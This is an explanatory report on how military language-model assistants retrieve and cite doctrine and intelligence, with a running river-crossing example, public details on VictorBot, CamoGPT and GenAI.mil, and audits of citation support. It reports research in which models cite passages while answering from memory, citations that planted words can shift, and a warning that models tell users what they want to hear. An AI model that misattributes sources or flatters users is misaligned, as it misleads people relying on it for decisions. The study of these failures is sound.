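# Doctrine citations and source links as credibility signals in military language-model tools

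## How a military assistant finds and cites its sources

A military language-model assistant is a program that answers staff questions in ordinary prose from a store of documents such as field manuals, lessons-learned reports and intelligence reports. Much of this material is doctrine, the officially approved principles, procedures and terms by which a force operates. The assistant uses a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent text. Many of these assistants show citations, markers in or under an answer that name the source document and sometimes the page or paragraph. A citation that the reader can click to open the document or passage is a source link. Citations let readers check an answer against the stored material. They can also work as a credibility signal, a visible feature that leads readers to believe an answer more, whether or not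 the feature bears on correctness.

In a hypothetical case, a captain on a brigade staff planning a river crossing asks the assistant how far back from the river the holding areas should be and whether enemy artillery can reach them. The assistant answers that holding areas should lie at least 3 km from the near bank, citing paragraph 4-17 of a manual on river crossings. It adds that the enemy rocket battery north of the river has withdrawn out of range, citing intelligence report 231. The manual, the report and the distance are invented.

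### From the question to the passages

Such an answer usually comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds passages in a document store and a language model then writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Retrieval is necessary because a model's knowledge stops when its training stops. Report 231 is three days old, so no training run last year could have included it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that further training on new material is expensive and degrades what the model could already do.

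Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of every manual and report and cuts it into passages, which engineers call chunks. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an assistant they designed around a Brazilian Air Force manual. Its passages are 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each shares 128 tokens with its neighbor, so that a sentence at the boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in one of them. The system stores the document title and page number with each passage, and citations depend on these labels. A tool that stores only page numbers can reliably cite a page, but it can cite "paragraph 4-17" only if the model copies that number from the passage.

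An embedding model, a separate program, then turns each passage into a vector: a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the Brazilian system, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The captain's question goes through the same program. The software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p by cosine similarity,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In this way a question about "holding areas" can find a paragraph that uses only the words "waiting areas". The method is weaker on exact strings. Tang and colleagues regard keyword search, which matches the terms themselves, as often the safer choice for identifiers and proper names, and a staff question is full of those. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two rankings.

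In the Brazilian design, the vector search returns 20 candidate passages. A second model then processes the question together with each candidate and scores the pair again, which is slower and more precise. The software drops any candidate that scores below 0.1 and passes at most five to the language model that writes the answer, so paragraph 4-17 would be left out if it ranked sixth. The limit is there because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

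*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states, "The LLM plays no part in retrieval." A citation from such a system therefore points to one of a few passages that scored well on similarity, not to a source the model chose after surveying the literature. Similarity scores don't reflect a document's authority or date.

That describes a fixed pipeline. In the newer agentic form of RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. For the captain's question, it might search the manuals, then the intelligence reports, and search again if the first report named a different river. But the model can also decide that it doesn't need to search, and Tang and colleagues call models poor judges of what they know.

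However the passages arrive, software combines them with the question and some standing instructions into one long input, and the model writes an answer. The Brazilian system's instructions require the model to cite its sources and keep to the retrieved text. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, so a sentence in the answer can come from the passages, the training or both.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

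*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of adding citation markers to a model's text. In generation-time citation, the model produces the text and the markers together. In post-hoc citation, the model finishes a draft and a separate step adds the markers.

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of its Claude models that adds citations as the model writes. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model produces coded references to them, and the software converts each reference into quoted text with a location, which for a PDF is a page range. Because the quoted words come from a supplied document, an invented source is very unlikely. The feature cannot cite images, or scans without extractable text, which would be a problem for a library of old manuals. Anthropic also tells developers who extract data field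 by field to check that every field has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that adds citations to finished text. The service compares each sentence with up to 200 reference passages and cites a passage only if it supports the whole sentence. In Google's example, a sentence saying that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in *Titanic* gets no citation, because only Winslet did. A threshold between 0 and 1, set to 0.6 by default, controls how strong the match must be. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations.

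A service that adds citations to finished text can add them to any text, including a sentence that a captain typed from memory. Its citations therefore show that some passage agrees with the sentence, but not that the sentence came from that passage. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used this method to make the genuine citations for their experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. ChatGPT answered a question, software sent the answer to a Google search, and the top results became the numbered sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call post-hoc citations "unfaithful to the model by design".

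A matching step looks for text that agrees with the draft, so it can cite outdated doctrine. Suppose the model reproduces a figure of 3 km from an old edition of the manual, the new edition gives 5 km, and both are in the store. The matching step cites the old edition because it agrees with the draft, and the captain sees no sign of a conflict. If paragraph 4-17 of the current manual does give 3 km, then 3 km is the doctrine, and for that single sentence it seems not to matter where the model got the figure.

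Saxena and colleagues nonetheless recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes work, and their results give this some support. On one set of open-domain questions, the best-developed post-hoc method cited 75% of the sources it should have, compared with 37% for the generation-time method. On a fact-checking set, generation-time citation scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources, while post-hoc citation scored 75% for correctness and covered 74%. These scores measure whether the answer cites the right documents, not where the answer came from. Nearly all of them come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

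A citation marker written together with the sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from the cited passage either. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by altering the retrieved passages. For the captain's question, this would mean changing 3 km to 7 km in every retrieved passage and asking again. An answer of 7 km would have come from the passages, and an answer of 3 km from the model's memory. On general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia passages, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified, depending on which of six open models was used. The four larger models put citations on 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as on claims that did come from the passages. The percentages from memory are rough because they depend on how the passages are altered. On one model, the rate rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false date moved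 further from the true one.

Comparing a sentence with its cited passage cannot reveal that the assistant answered from memory when the two agree, as they often will in ordinary use. Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. This result is partly due to weaknesses in the checkers, which missed plainly different numbers in the doctored passages.

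In that study, a mid-sized model drew 13.2% of its claims from memory when it could have produced the figure without any passages, and 2.9% when it could not. Publicly released manuals are probably in the training data, but last night's intelligence report is not. If the pattern carries over, models will rely on memory more in answers about doctrine than in answers about the current enemy, and they may draw on an old edition. This extrapolates from encyclopedia facts, mostly dates, and from models of at most 14 billion parameters.

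In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether a few matching words could change which source a model cites. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, left the other passages alone and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the television episode. The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims in two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a set built on web text. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported up to 57% with a different model, but they counted only the answers in which the original statement reappeared, which makes the denominator smaller. Both results show how easily a few matching words can move a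 citation, but they don't measure how often citations are misplaced when nobody has altered the passages.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) suggest a possible mechanism in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They swapped internal signals in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The model's tendency to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and it seemed to develop in parallel with the answer rather than result from it. The study used one small model and one-sentence documents, so it is thin evidence about tools in service, but the result is consistent with the effect of the planted words.

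### Five ways a citation can fail

A citation supports a statement when the cited passage, read in context, establishes that statement. The captain's citations can fail to do this in four ways, and they can mislead in a fifth way even when they do support the statement.

A citation may point to a document or paragraph that does not exist. For example, an answer might cite paragraph 4-71 when chapter 4 ends at 4-40. Wallat and colleagues associate invented references mainly with models that have no retrieval, and consider them relatively easy to spot. A RAG tool that builds its citation markers from stored labels should rarely invent references, but a tool that lets the model write them as ordinary text lacks this protection.

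A cited document may exist but be irrelevant. For example, paragraph 4-17 may cover field laundry. The Batman plot summary is an experimental example of this problem, and anyone who opens the link can see that it is irrelevant.

The passage may be relevant without supporting the claim. Here, paragraph 4-17 covers what holding areas are for and who controls traffic in them, but gives no distance. A marker placed by matching names would tend to point to this kind of paragraph. The error is harder to catch than a citation to a passage on field laundry, because a hurried captain who clicks through may stop after seeing the right heading and the expected vocabulary.

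The passage may support the claim only with a qualification that the answer omits. Report 231 reads "probably withdrew, single source, unconfirmed", but the answer is that the battery has withdrawn. Or the 3 km minimum applies only once friendly troops hold the far bank, and the answer leaves out that condition. Sometimes the model drops the qualification when it summarizes. It may also receive only the rule, because the document was split into passages between the rule and its exception. A source link that opens only that passage will then hide the exception from the captain too, who will need the full page to see it.

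Finally, the passage may fully support the claim but come from a superseded manual. Paragraph 4-17 gives 3 km without conditions, but a newer edition gives 5 km, and the old one no longer has official standing. Comparing the sentence with the passage won't reveal the error, because detecting it requires information from outside the passage, such as the edition date. A similarity search is also unlikely to favor the new edition when the two use nearly the same words.

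Builders can guard against this with better labels. The retrieval system in *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) holds five yearly editions each of the US federal criminal code and the federal sentencing guidelines, and stores the year with every passage so that a search can be limited to the right edition. Dantas and colleagues have their system discard its saved search results whenever someone uploads a new manual. They write that this guarantees the latest guidance, but it does so only if someone also removes the old manual from the store, because the labels they list (title, identifier, page number and passage type) include neither edition nor status. The problem is wider where users fill the store themselves, because the store is then only as current as the files they upload. CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, says users can do this in the US Army's CamoGPT prototype.

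### What the presence of a citation is worth

Trust is a reader's stated belief that an answer or tool is accurate, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is acting on an answer, as when the captain draws the holding areas at 3 km. Over-reliance is following an answer that is wrong. Trust and reliance do not always match. The captain may rate the answer nine out of ten and phone the engineers anyway, or rate it four and use it because the order is due in twenty minutes. Ding and colleagues note that in earlier studies, increased trust did not necessarily increase reliance.

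One account of trust, which borrows from the philosopher Annette Baier, holds that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone with the car. On this view, opening a source is a sign of low trust. That inference is weaker in a headquarters, where habit, orders and time pressure also affect who opens which sources.

High trust is reasonable when a tool is nearly always right. The presence of a citation justifies more belief in an answer only if right answers carry citations more often than wrong ones. An answer must be right for the captain's purpose, so an accurate copy of a superseded rule counts as wrong.

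Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. The table compares two invented citation habits.

| | Cites almost everything | Cites selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers with a citation | 95% (760) | 90% (720) |
| Share of wrong answers with a citation | 90% (180) | 30% (60) |
| Chance that a cited answer is right | 760 of 940, about 81% | 720 of 780, about 92% |
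| Chance that an uncited answer is right | 40 of 60, about 67% | 80 of 220, about 36% |

With the first habit, the sight of a citation should move the captain from 80% to 81%, which is to say hardly at all. With the second it should move her to 92%, and a missing citation becomes a serious warning. The same sum in odds shows what drives the result:

odds after seeing a citation = odds before × (share of right answers cited ÷ share of wrong answers cited).

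The odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1 before taking citations into account. A citation multiplies those odds by 1.06 under the first citing habit and by 3 under the second. The multiplier depends on how often the tool cites sources in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, not on how often it cites overall. If a tool cites sources in every answer, the multiplier is 1, and the presence of a citation carries no information about correctness.

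Some common design choices tend to make citations about as frequent on wrong sentences as on right ones. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and an instruction to attribute everything, like the one in the Brazilian system, tends to have the same effect. Abbas and colleagues found near-equal citation rates for claims from memory and claims from passages, which also suggests that citations do little to distinguish right from wrong, although their study compared claims by origin, not correctness. A matching threshold like Google's could make citations less frequent on wrong sentences if those sentences match the stored documents less well than right ones do, but a sentence from a superseded manual that is still in the store matches perfectly.

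Reading the cited source provides evidence beyond the citation itself. In another example with invented numbers, a captain using the assistant that cites almost everything reads each cited passage and finds support for 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. Of the 940 cited answers, 646 right ones and 27 wrong ones pass her check, so an answer that passes is right about 96% of the time. One that fails is right about 43% of the time. The citation alone raises the chance that an answer is right by one percentage point, and passing her check raises it by another fifteen. But if the 27 wrong answers that passed rest on superseded manuals, rereading the same passages more carefully will not reveal the errors.

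## Military tools that cite sources, and what is publicly known about them

US officials have described citations more clearly for the Army's VictorBot than for the Pentagon's much larger tools. VictorBot is the chatbot in Victor, a platform that also includes a Reddit-style forum where soldiers post questions and observations and others reply from experience. VictorBot reads the posts, writes an answer and cites the threads it used, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, which summarizes a WIRED interview with Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer. NDTV, summarizing the same WIRED report, says its answers link to what other service members have shared, so readers can probably open the source. One question VictorBot is meant to answer is how to configure electromagnetic warfare systems for a mission, according to Semafor's *The US Army is developing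 its own chatbot* (2026).

A citation to a whole thread is imprecise. Suppose the captain planning the river crossing asks how far back to put holding areas, and VictorBot answers 3 km, citing a thread in which one engineer company kept its trucks 3 km back and another moved to 5 km after losing some. The link takes her to the right discussion, but she has to read all of it to learn that the units disagreed. Each post is also one soldier's account, which nobody has approved as doctrine.

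The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes a broader tool, a mobile app that combines the doctrine library with soldiers' experience and gives "synthesized answers", so that users no longer search several systems. The Army doesn't mention citations in that release, but it promises soldiers "only the most relevant resources", which could mean source links or an ordinary list of search results. A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing the app in August 2026, and the Army planned to release it to the whole force in the fall.

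Press accounts also say Victor was "trained" on data from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and IBTimes UK reports that the data came from more than 500 repositories. Training doesn't record which document a model learned something from, so the threads that VictorBot cites probably come from retrieval. But Miller also said that the Army is working with an outside vendor to fine-tune the models, or train them further on selected material. If that material includes the records VictorBot searches, the results of Abbas and colleagues suggest that the model would answer from memory more often, making its citations less informative about where an answer came from.

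IBTimes UK calls the data classified, but the Army's release doesn't. It would also be unusual to put classified reports in a phone app for squad leaders in the motor pool.

### CamoGPT and NIPRGPT

The Army's AI Integration Center developed CamoGPT, and the Air Force and its research laboratory developed NIPRGPT. Both are general chat tools. The U.S. Marine Corps (2024), in *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities*, told its members they could use both tools and listed RAG and file upload as features of each. CamoGPT ran on the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPR, and its secret network, SIPR. NIPRGPT ran only on the unclassified network, so only CamoGPT could be used with secret documents.

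Neither feature list includes citations. RAG doesn't guarantee them, because software can put passages from a manual into the model's input and show the user only the answer. The tools may well have displayed file names or page numbers, but the Marine Corps didn't tell its members to look for them.

It is also unclear who chooses the documents. Tradewinds, the Pentagon's marketplace for AI products, lists shared workspaces among CamoGPT's features. A user collects files and prompts in a workspace and invites colleagues to use them, so one officer's upload becomes a source for everyone there. If a planner uploaded the old river-crossing manual two years ago, a captain who joins today gets her 3 km from that file, and a citation might show her only the name that the planner gave it. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*, from January 2026, describes answers built on Army data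 such as internal doctrine and training materials. Those materials could come from a library that the Army keeps current or from users' own uploads.

Official descriptions disagree on what CamoGPT is. The Marine Corps suggested using it to write awards, summarize reports and draft weekly situation reports. In *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Pharathikoune (2025) calls it a platform that optimizes maintenance, logistics and supply chains. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* describes it as an Army-specific chatbot with 75,000 users, first deployed in spring 2024. Tradewinds lists CamoGPT at technology readiness level 4, when engineers are normally still testing components in a laboratory.

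The military has since shifted from both tools toward newer ones. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT was going back to research and development, now that soldiers had the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which offers more than 23 commercial models. The Air Force had announced plans to phase out NIPRGPT. The Coast Guard was still improving its own tool, Ask Hamilton.

Army doctrine writers also use these systems. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, they started with CamoGPT because no other tool had access to controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. They have since moved to commercial tools, and they use AI to generate ideas, edit grammar and analyze reports. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes an in-house tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a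 job that could once take days. An assistant may therefore one day cite a paragraph from a manual that started as a model's suggestion, although the paragraph becomes doctrine only when the Army approves it.

### GenAI.mil

Most US military users now reach a language model through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened to troops, civilian employees and contractors in December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini for Government. Within two months, every military branch except the Coast Guard had made the portal its main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). The portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

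All three models are cleared only for sensitive unclassified data. The captain can ask about the river-crossing manual if it is unclassified, but she cannot upload report 231 if it is secret. That may change. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

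Gemini can search at least three kinds of material through the portal. It can search the web through Google Search and, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), any files the user supplies. In June 2026 the Pentagon also began adding the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defense policy documents. Brookings traces GAMECHANGER to a 2018-2022 project to gather the statutes, presidential orders, regulations and departmental guidance that govern the Pentagon's work. Most of this is policy, which assigns authority and duties, rather than the doctrine a captain would want when looking up the distance between a holding area and a river.

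The GAMECHANGER move matters for citations because a chatbot returns an answer, while a search engine returns documents that the user has to open to learn anything. In a chatbot, a citation may be the only visible route back to the document. CDAO (2026) announced that the old application would close on June 26, the day a test version of the policy search opened on GenAI.mil, with the full version due later in the summer. In the announcement, CDAO didn't say whether the new version names the regulation behind an answer or opens it at the right paragraph.

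CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), published when the portal opened, advertises RAG and grounding in Google Search but doesn't describe what the reader sees. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs as the core of ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT. For Grok, Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes a list of reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable playbooks. The department promised "a familiar commercial experience" with ChatGPT Mil, and commercial chatbots usually show links when they search the web, so ChatGPT Mil probably does too. It is harder to guess whether it cites uploaded manuals.

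GenAI.mil does not include Claude. Vincent reports that a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons stopped the plan to add it. The quoted passages and page ranges that Anthropic documents for Claude therefore do not show what GenAI.mil users see.

| Tool | What it searches | Citations, in public descriptions | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| VictorBot | Soldiers' posts, lessons learned, doctrine | Cites threads, probably with links | In testing from August 2026; wider release planned for fall |
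| CamoGPT | Uploaded files; Army doctrine and training material | Absent from the Marine Corps' feature list | Research platform as of January 2026 |
| NIPRGPT | Uploaded files | Absent from the Marine Corps' feature list | Air Force plans to phase it out, as of January 2026 |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | The web, uploaded files, defense policy documents | Absent from CDAO's announcements | In use since December 2025 |
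| ChatGPT Mil | Uploaded files | Absent from the launch announcement | In use since August 2026 |
| Grok for Government | Not specified | Absent from the features Lopez quotes | In use since August 2026 |

The designers of the Brazilian Air Force assistant published its passage length, document labels and instruction to cite sources. The Pentagon gave none of these details when it launched Gemini or ChatGPT Mil for a workforce of 3 million.

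### What the user numbers measure

The Pentagon often publishes user counts for GenAI.mil. It had counted more than a million people by early February 2026 and 1.3 million by May. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported 1.5 million on June 12, and CDAO gave 1.6 million two weeks later. On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal.

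*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), dated two days after Mazol's remarks, attributes the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. That figure is larger than Mazol's, but a weekly count of people cannot exceed the number who have ever used the portal. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, or the weekly figure may count something other than individuals, such as accounts or sessions. The arrival of ChatGPT three weeks earlier may have drawn in new people, but that alone doesn't reconcile the two numbers.

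Use is also very uneven. CDO Magazine reports 57 million prompts from the 1.3 million users in May, or about 44 each since December. That is fewer than two a week, though somewhat more for people who joined late. But Mazol estimated that half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day", so a minority probably accounts for most of the traffic.

Much of that traffic may have little to do with doctrine, and a request to make an email more polite gives the user no source to check. The Marine Corps suggested using NIPRGPT for complex emails, policy drafts and code. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested that logisticians use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply updates and draft transportation requirements. Pentagon and OpenAI officials also told Nextgov that they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. Lauren Kahn, an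 analyst at Georgetown University, told WIRED that even Victor's clearest near-term value is in administrative and logistical work.

These counts show that the tools are widely used, but not how many users have ever seen a citation. They also can't show whether a citation made anyone believe an answer more. That would take click records, or an experiment in which only some users see citations. The Pentagon's announcements and the press reports on them include neither.

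### The makers' case and the duty to review

Miller argues that VictorBot is less likely to make errors, and that soldiers can trace what it tells them, because it grounds each answer in Army records and names them. CDAO makes a stronger claim for GenAI.mil. It says RAG and Google Search "ensure outputs are reliable" and dramatically reduce the risk of invented answers.

The two parts of the argument need different evidence. Grounding can make answers more accurate even if the reader never sees a source, and comparing error rates with and without retrieval would test this. CDAO published no such comparison at the launch, and IBTimes UK reports none from Miller. Tracing helps only when somebody opens the source and reads it, so testing that part would require evidence about whether readers do this.

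Miller also told WIRED that Victor can "cite all of the lessons learned" from different units, which is more than retrieval normally delivers. A RAG system usually passes the model only a handful of passages. If forty units have posted about river crossings, a captain who asks about them may get an answer based on the five posts that best match her wording. She would see five citations that agree and nothing from the other thirty-five units, some of which may have learned the opposite. Victor may retrieve more than five posts, but some limit is hard to avoid.

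Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told WIRED that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that he could imagine this being especially worrisome in intelligence analysis. Citations may not help much, because a captain who hopes the enemy rockets have gone may phrase her question that way, and a large store of reports probably contains one that agrees with her.

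The official instructions to users are much more cautious than the makers' claims. In a message, the Marine Corps called CamoGPT and NIPRGPT experimental and warned that they could produce "misleading, inaccurate, or entirely incorrect results". Both tools already had RAG, which CDAO credited a year later with making GenAI.mil reliable. The Marine Corps made users responsible for "sufficient human review" before they accept or use any output, but it didn't define "sufficient" or tell them to open the underlying documents. The message predates GenAI.mil and doesn't cover it.

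Pharathikoune is stricter, saying that a subject matter expert should always review what CamoGPT and NIPRGPT produce to confirm that it is accurate, up to date and relevant to the situation. An expert is especially useful for checking that the information is up to date. For example, an engineer who knows the current manual might notice at once that the assistant has cited a superseded one.

But the captain asks the assistant because she isn't the engineer. VictorBot's selling point, according to IBTimes UK, is that soldiers no longer have to find the right specialist or search scattered manuals. If an expert has to review every answer, they still need the specialist. Source links could reduce this problem, since reading one paragraph takes far less time than finding it, and the captain could send the engineer a link with her question. That is probably the best practical argument for citations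 in these tools, but it holds only if the links open at the right place and people use them.

The Pentagon's leaders have emphasized use more than review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's message introducing GenAI.mil told the workforce to start using it immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", he wrote, and called it a teammate. Lopez presents the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers from three models can reveal errors, but if the captain uploads the same superseded manual to all three, they will probably all give her the 3 km figure and could all cite paragraph 4-17.

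The Army also wants speed. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Nielsen, who leads Victor, said that the Army was "getting away from Soldiers having to comb through a haystack of links". The same release describes leaders who must make critical decisions in a split second. A staff officer with an afternoon to plan a crossing can follow a link and read the paragraph around it, but a company commander under fire almost certainly can't, and would have to accept the answer and its citation without checking them.

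## Audits of whether cited sources support the answer

An officer who accepts an answer without opening its sources assumes that they support it. Researchers test that assumption with audits, in which people or software compare each cited source with the sentence that cites it. Most audits cover public tools that search the web. The audited tools most like a doctrine assistant are legal research tools, which search a publisher's own library.

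### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they accompany. Every sentence about the outside world counts as a statement, even an obvious one, but a question to the user does not.

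Suppose the captain asks how holding areas work and gets this invented answer:

| Sentence in the answer | Cited paragraph | What the paragraph supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Holding areas lie at least 3 km from the near bank. | 4-17 | The whole sentence |
| 2. Engineers run the holding areas, and military police control the routes between them. | 4-18 and 4-22 | 4-18 supports the first half, 4-22 the second |
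| 3. Vehicles leave only on the crossing commander's order. | 4-25 | Nothing; it lists the commander's staff |
| 4. Vehicles in a holding area stay 50 m apart. | None | |

The citations fully support sentences 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Precision takes more care because neither paragraph cited in sentence 2 is enough alone. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so by itself:

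precision = (F + P) / N,

where F is the number of citations that give full support, P is the number of partly supporting citations that meet this condition, and N is the total number of citations. Here precision is (1 + 2) / 4, or 75%. If paragraph 4-22 turned out to cover something else, 4-18 would stop counting too, and both measures would fall to 25%.

A tool can improve one measure without improving the other. Deleting the bad citation from sentence 3 raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 50%. Citing the whole chapter for every sentence would probably raise recall but sharply lower precision.

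Neither measure tests whether the answer is true. Sentence 1 counts as fully supported even if paragraph 4-17 comes from a superseded manual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a reader could verify a statement, not whether it was correct.

### Support in tools that search the web

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had trained annotators judge the results. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat's recall was only 11.1%, while the other three averaged 65%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, partly because it copied or closely paraphrased its sources.

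Copying from sources can make an answer less helpful. When Liu and colleagues asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but it didn't answer the question. Across the four engines, those with higher precision tended to get lower ratings for helpfulness (r = −0.96, though this is based on only four pairs of averages). A doctrine assistant that quoted paragraphs word for word could score 100% for precision and still tell the captain about the wrong kind of crossing.

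Recall also varied by question type. It was 63.4% for questions with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. A military question such as "How far back do holding areas go?" resembles the Wikipedia questions, while "Where should this brigade cross?" is closer to the essay questions, and no single paragraph will support the answer.

Web search has largely solved the problem of cited links that don't work. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on 1,200 medical questions. For the four models without web access, only 40% to 70% of the cited links worked. GPT-4 with Bing search didn't have this problem, but its sources didn't support about 30% of its statements. A later version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*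 (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports about the same share of unsupported statements for GPT-4o with web search.

The 2024 study used a lenient scoring rule: a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited next to a different sentence. A reader who opened only the source beside the sentence would sometimes have found less support than the score indicates. GPT-4 judged the support and agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

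Unsupported statements also seem to cluster. In one sample of GPT-4's answers, Wu and colleagues counted between four and five statements per answer. If 30% of statements were unsupported and these were spread randomly across answers, only about one answer in five would have none. Slightly more than half of the answers from GPT-4 with web search had none. If the pattern holds in a military tool, a captain who finds one bad citation should be more suspicious of the others in the same answer.

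Newer models that write long research reports also often cite working links that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For all eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, earlier reported citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for generative search engines and research agents.

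Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when models were allowed to use their tools more times, for example to run searches. Sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of 2 tool uses, 46% with a limit of 10, and 17% with a limit of 150. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload.

Part of this result may come from how Onweller and colleagues scored citations. Their software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a model that wrote more sentences per citation could score worse without citing any less carefully. The result is still a warning for agentic military tools that search many times before answering, but it doesn't apply to them directly because the study tested only web search and left out tools that cite an organization's internal documents.

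In the newest of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied its AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. Software found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human coders, finding support for 54 statements in a sample of 100, while the coders found support for 67. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. One overview's advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head appeared in none of the cited pages.

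That estimate leaves out 4,996 factual statements without a citation. Counting them as failures, as citation recall does, lowers the figure to about 40%. Overviews with no citations were also more common on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

Agnoli and colleagues mention two other audits of AI Overviews that found better support. In one, by Xu and colleagues, only 11% of claims lacked support, and in the other 33% did. Xu and colleagues used simpler questions and a different AI judge. Estimates for this one product run from 11% to over 40%, so it would be a mistake to treat any of them as the error rate of a military tool. The more dependable finding is that working links and relevant pages are much more common than full support.

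Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against checklists written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate (ρ = 0.01). Scores for accuracy and completeness also differed little between overviews with and without citations, which earned 39.2% and 40.4% of the available points, respectively.

This comparison covers whole answers, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, not errors. So a supported statement could still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one in the same overview.

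### The quality of the cited sources

A source can support a sentence and still be of poor quality. In July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania put 30 questions to nine chatbots and collected 1,517 references for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). One author rated each reference from 1 to 4 on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose (objectivity), then finalized the ratings with the other. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, with 15.48 out of 20, and Hunyuan-TurboS scored lowest, with 11.65.

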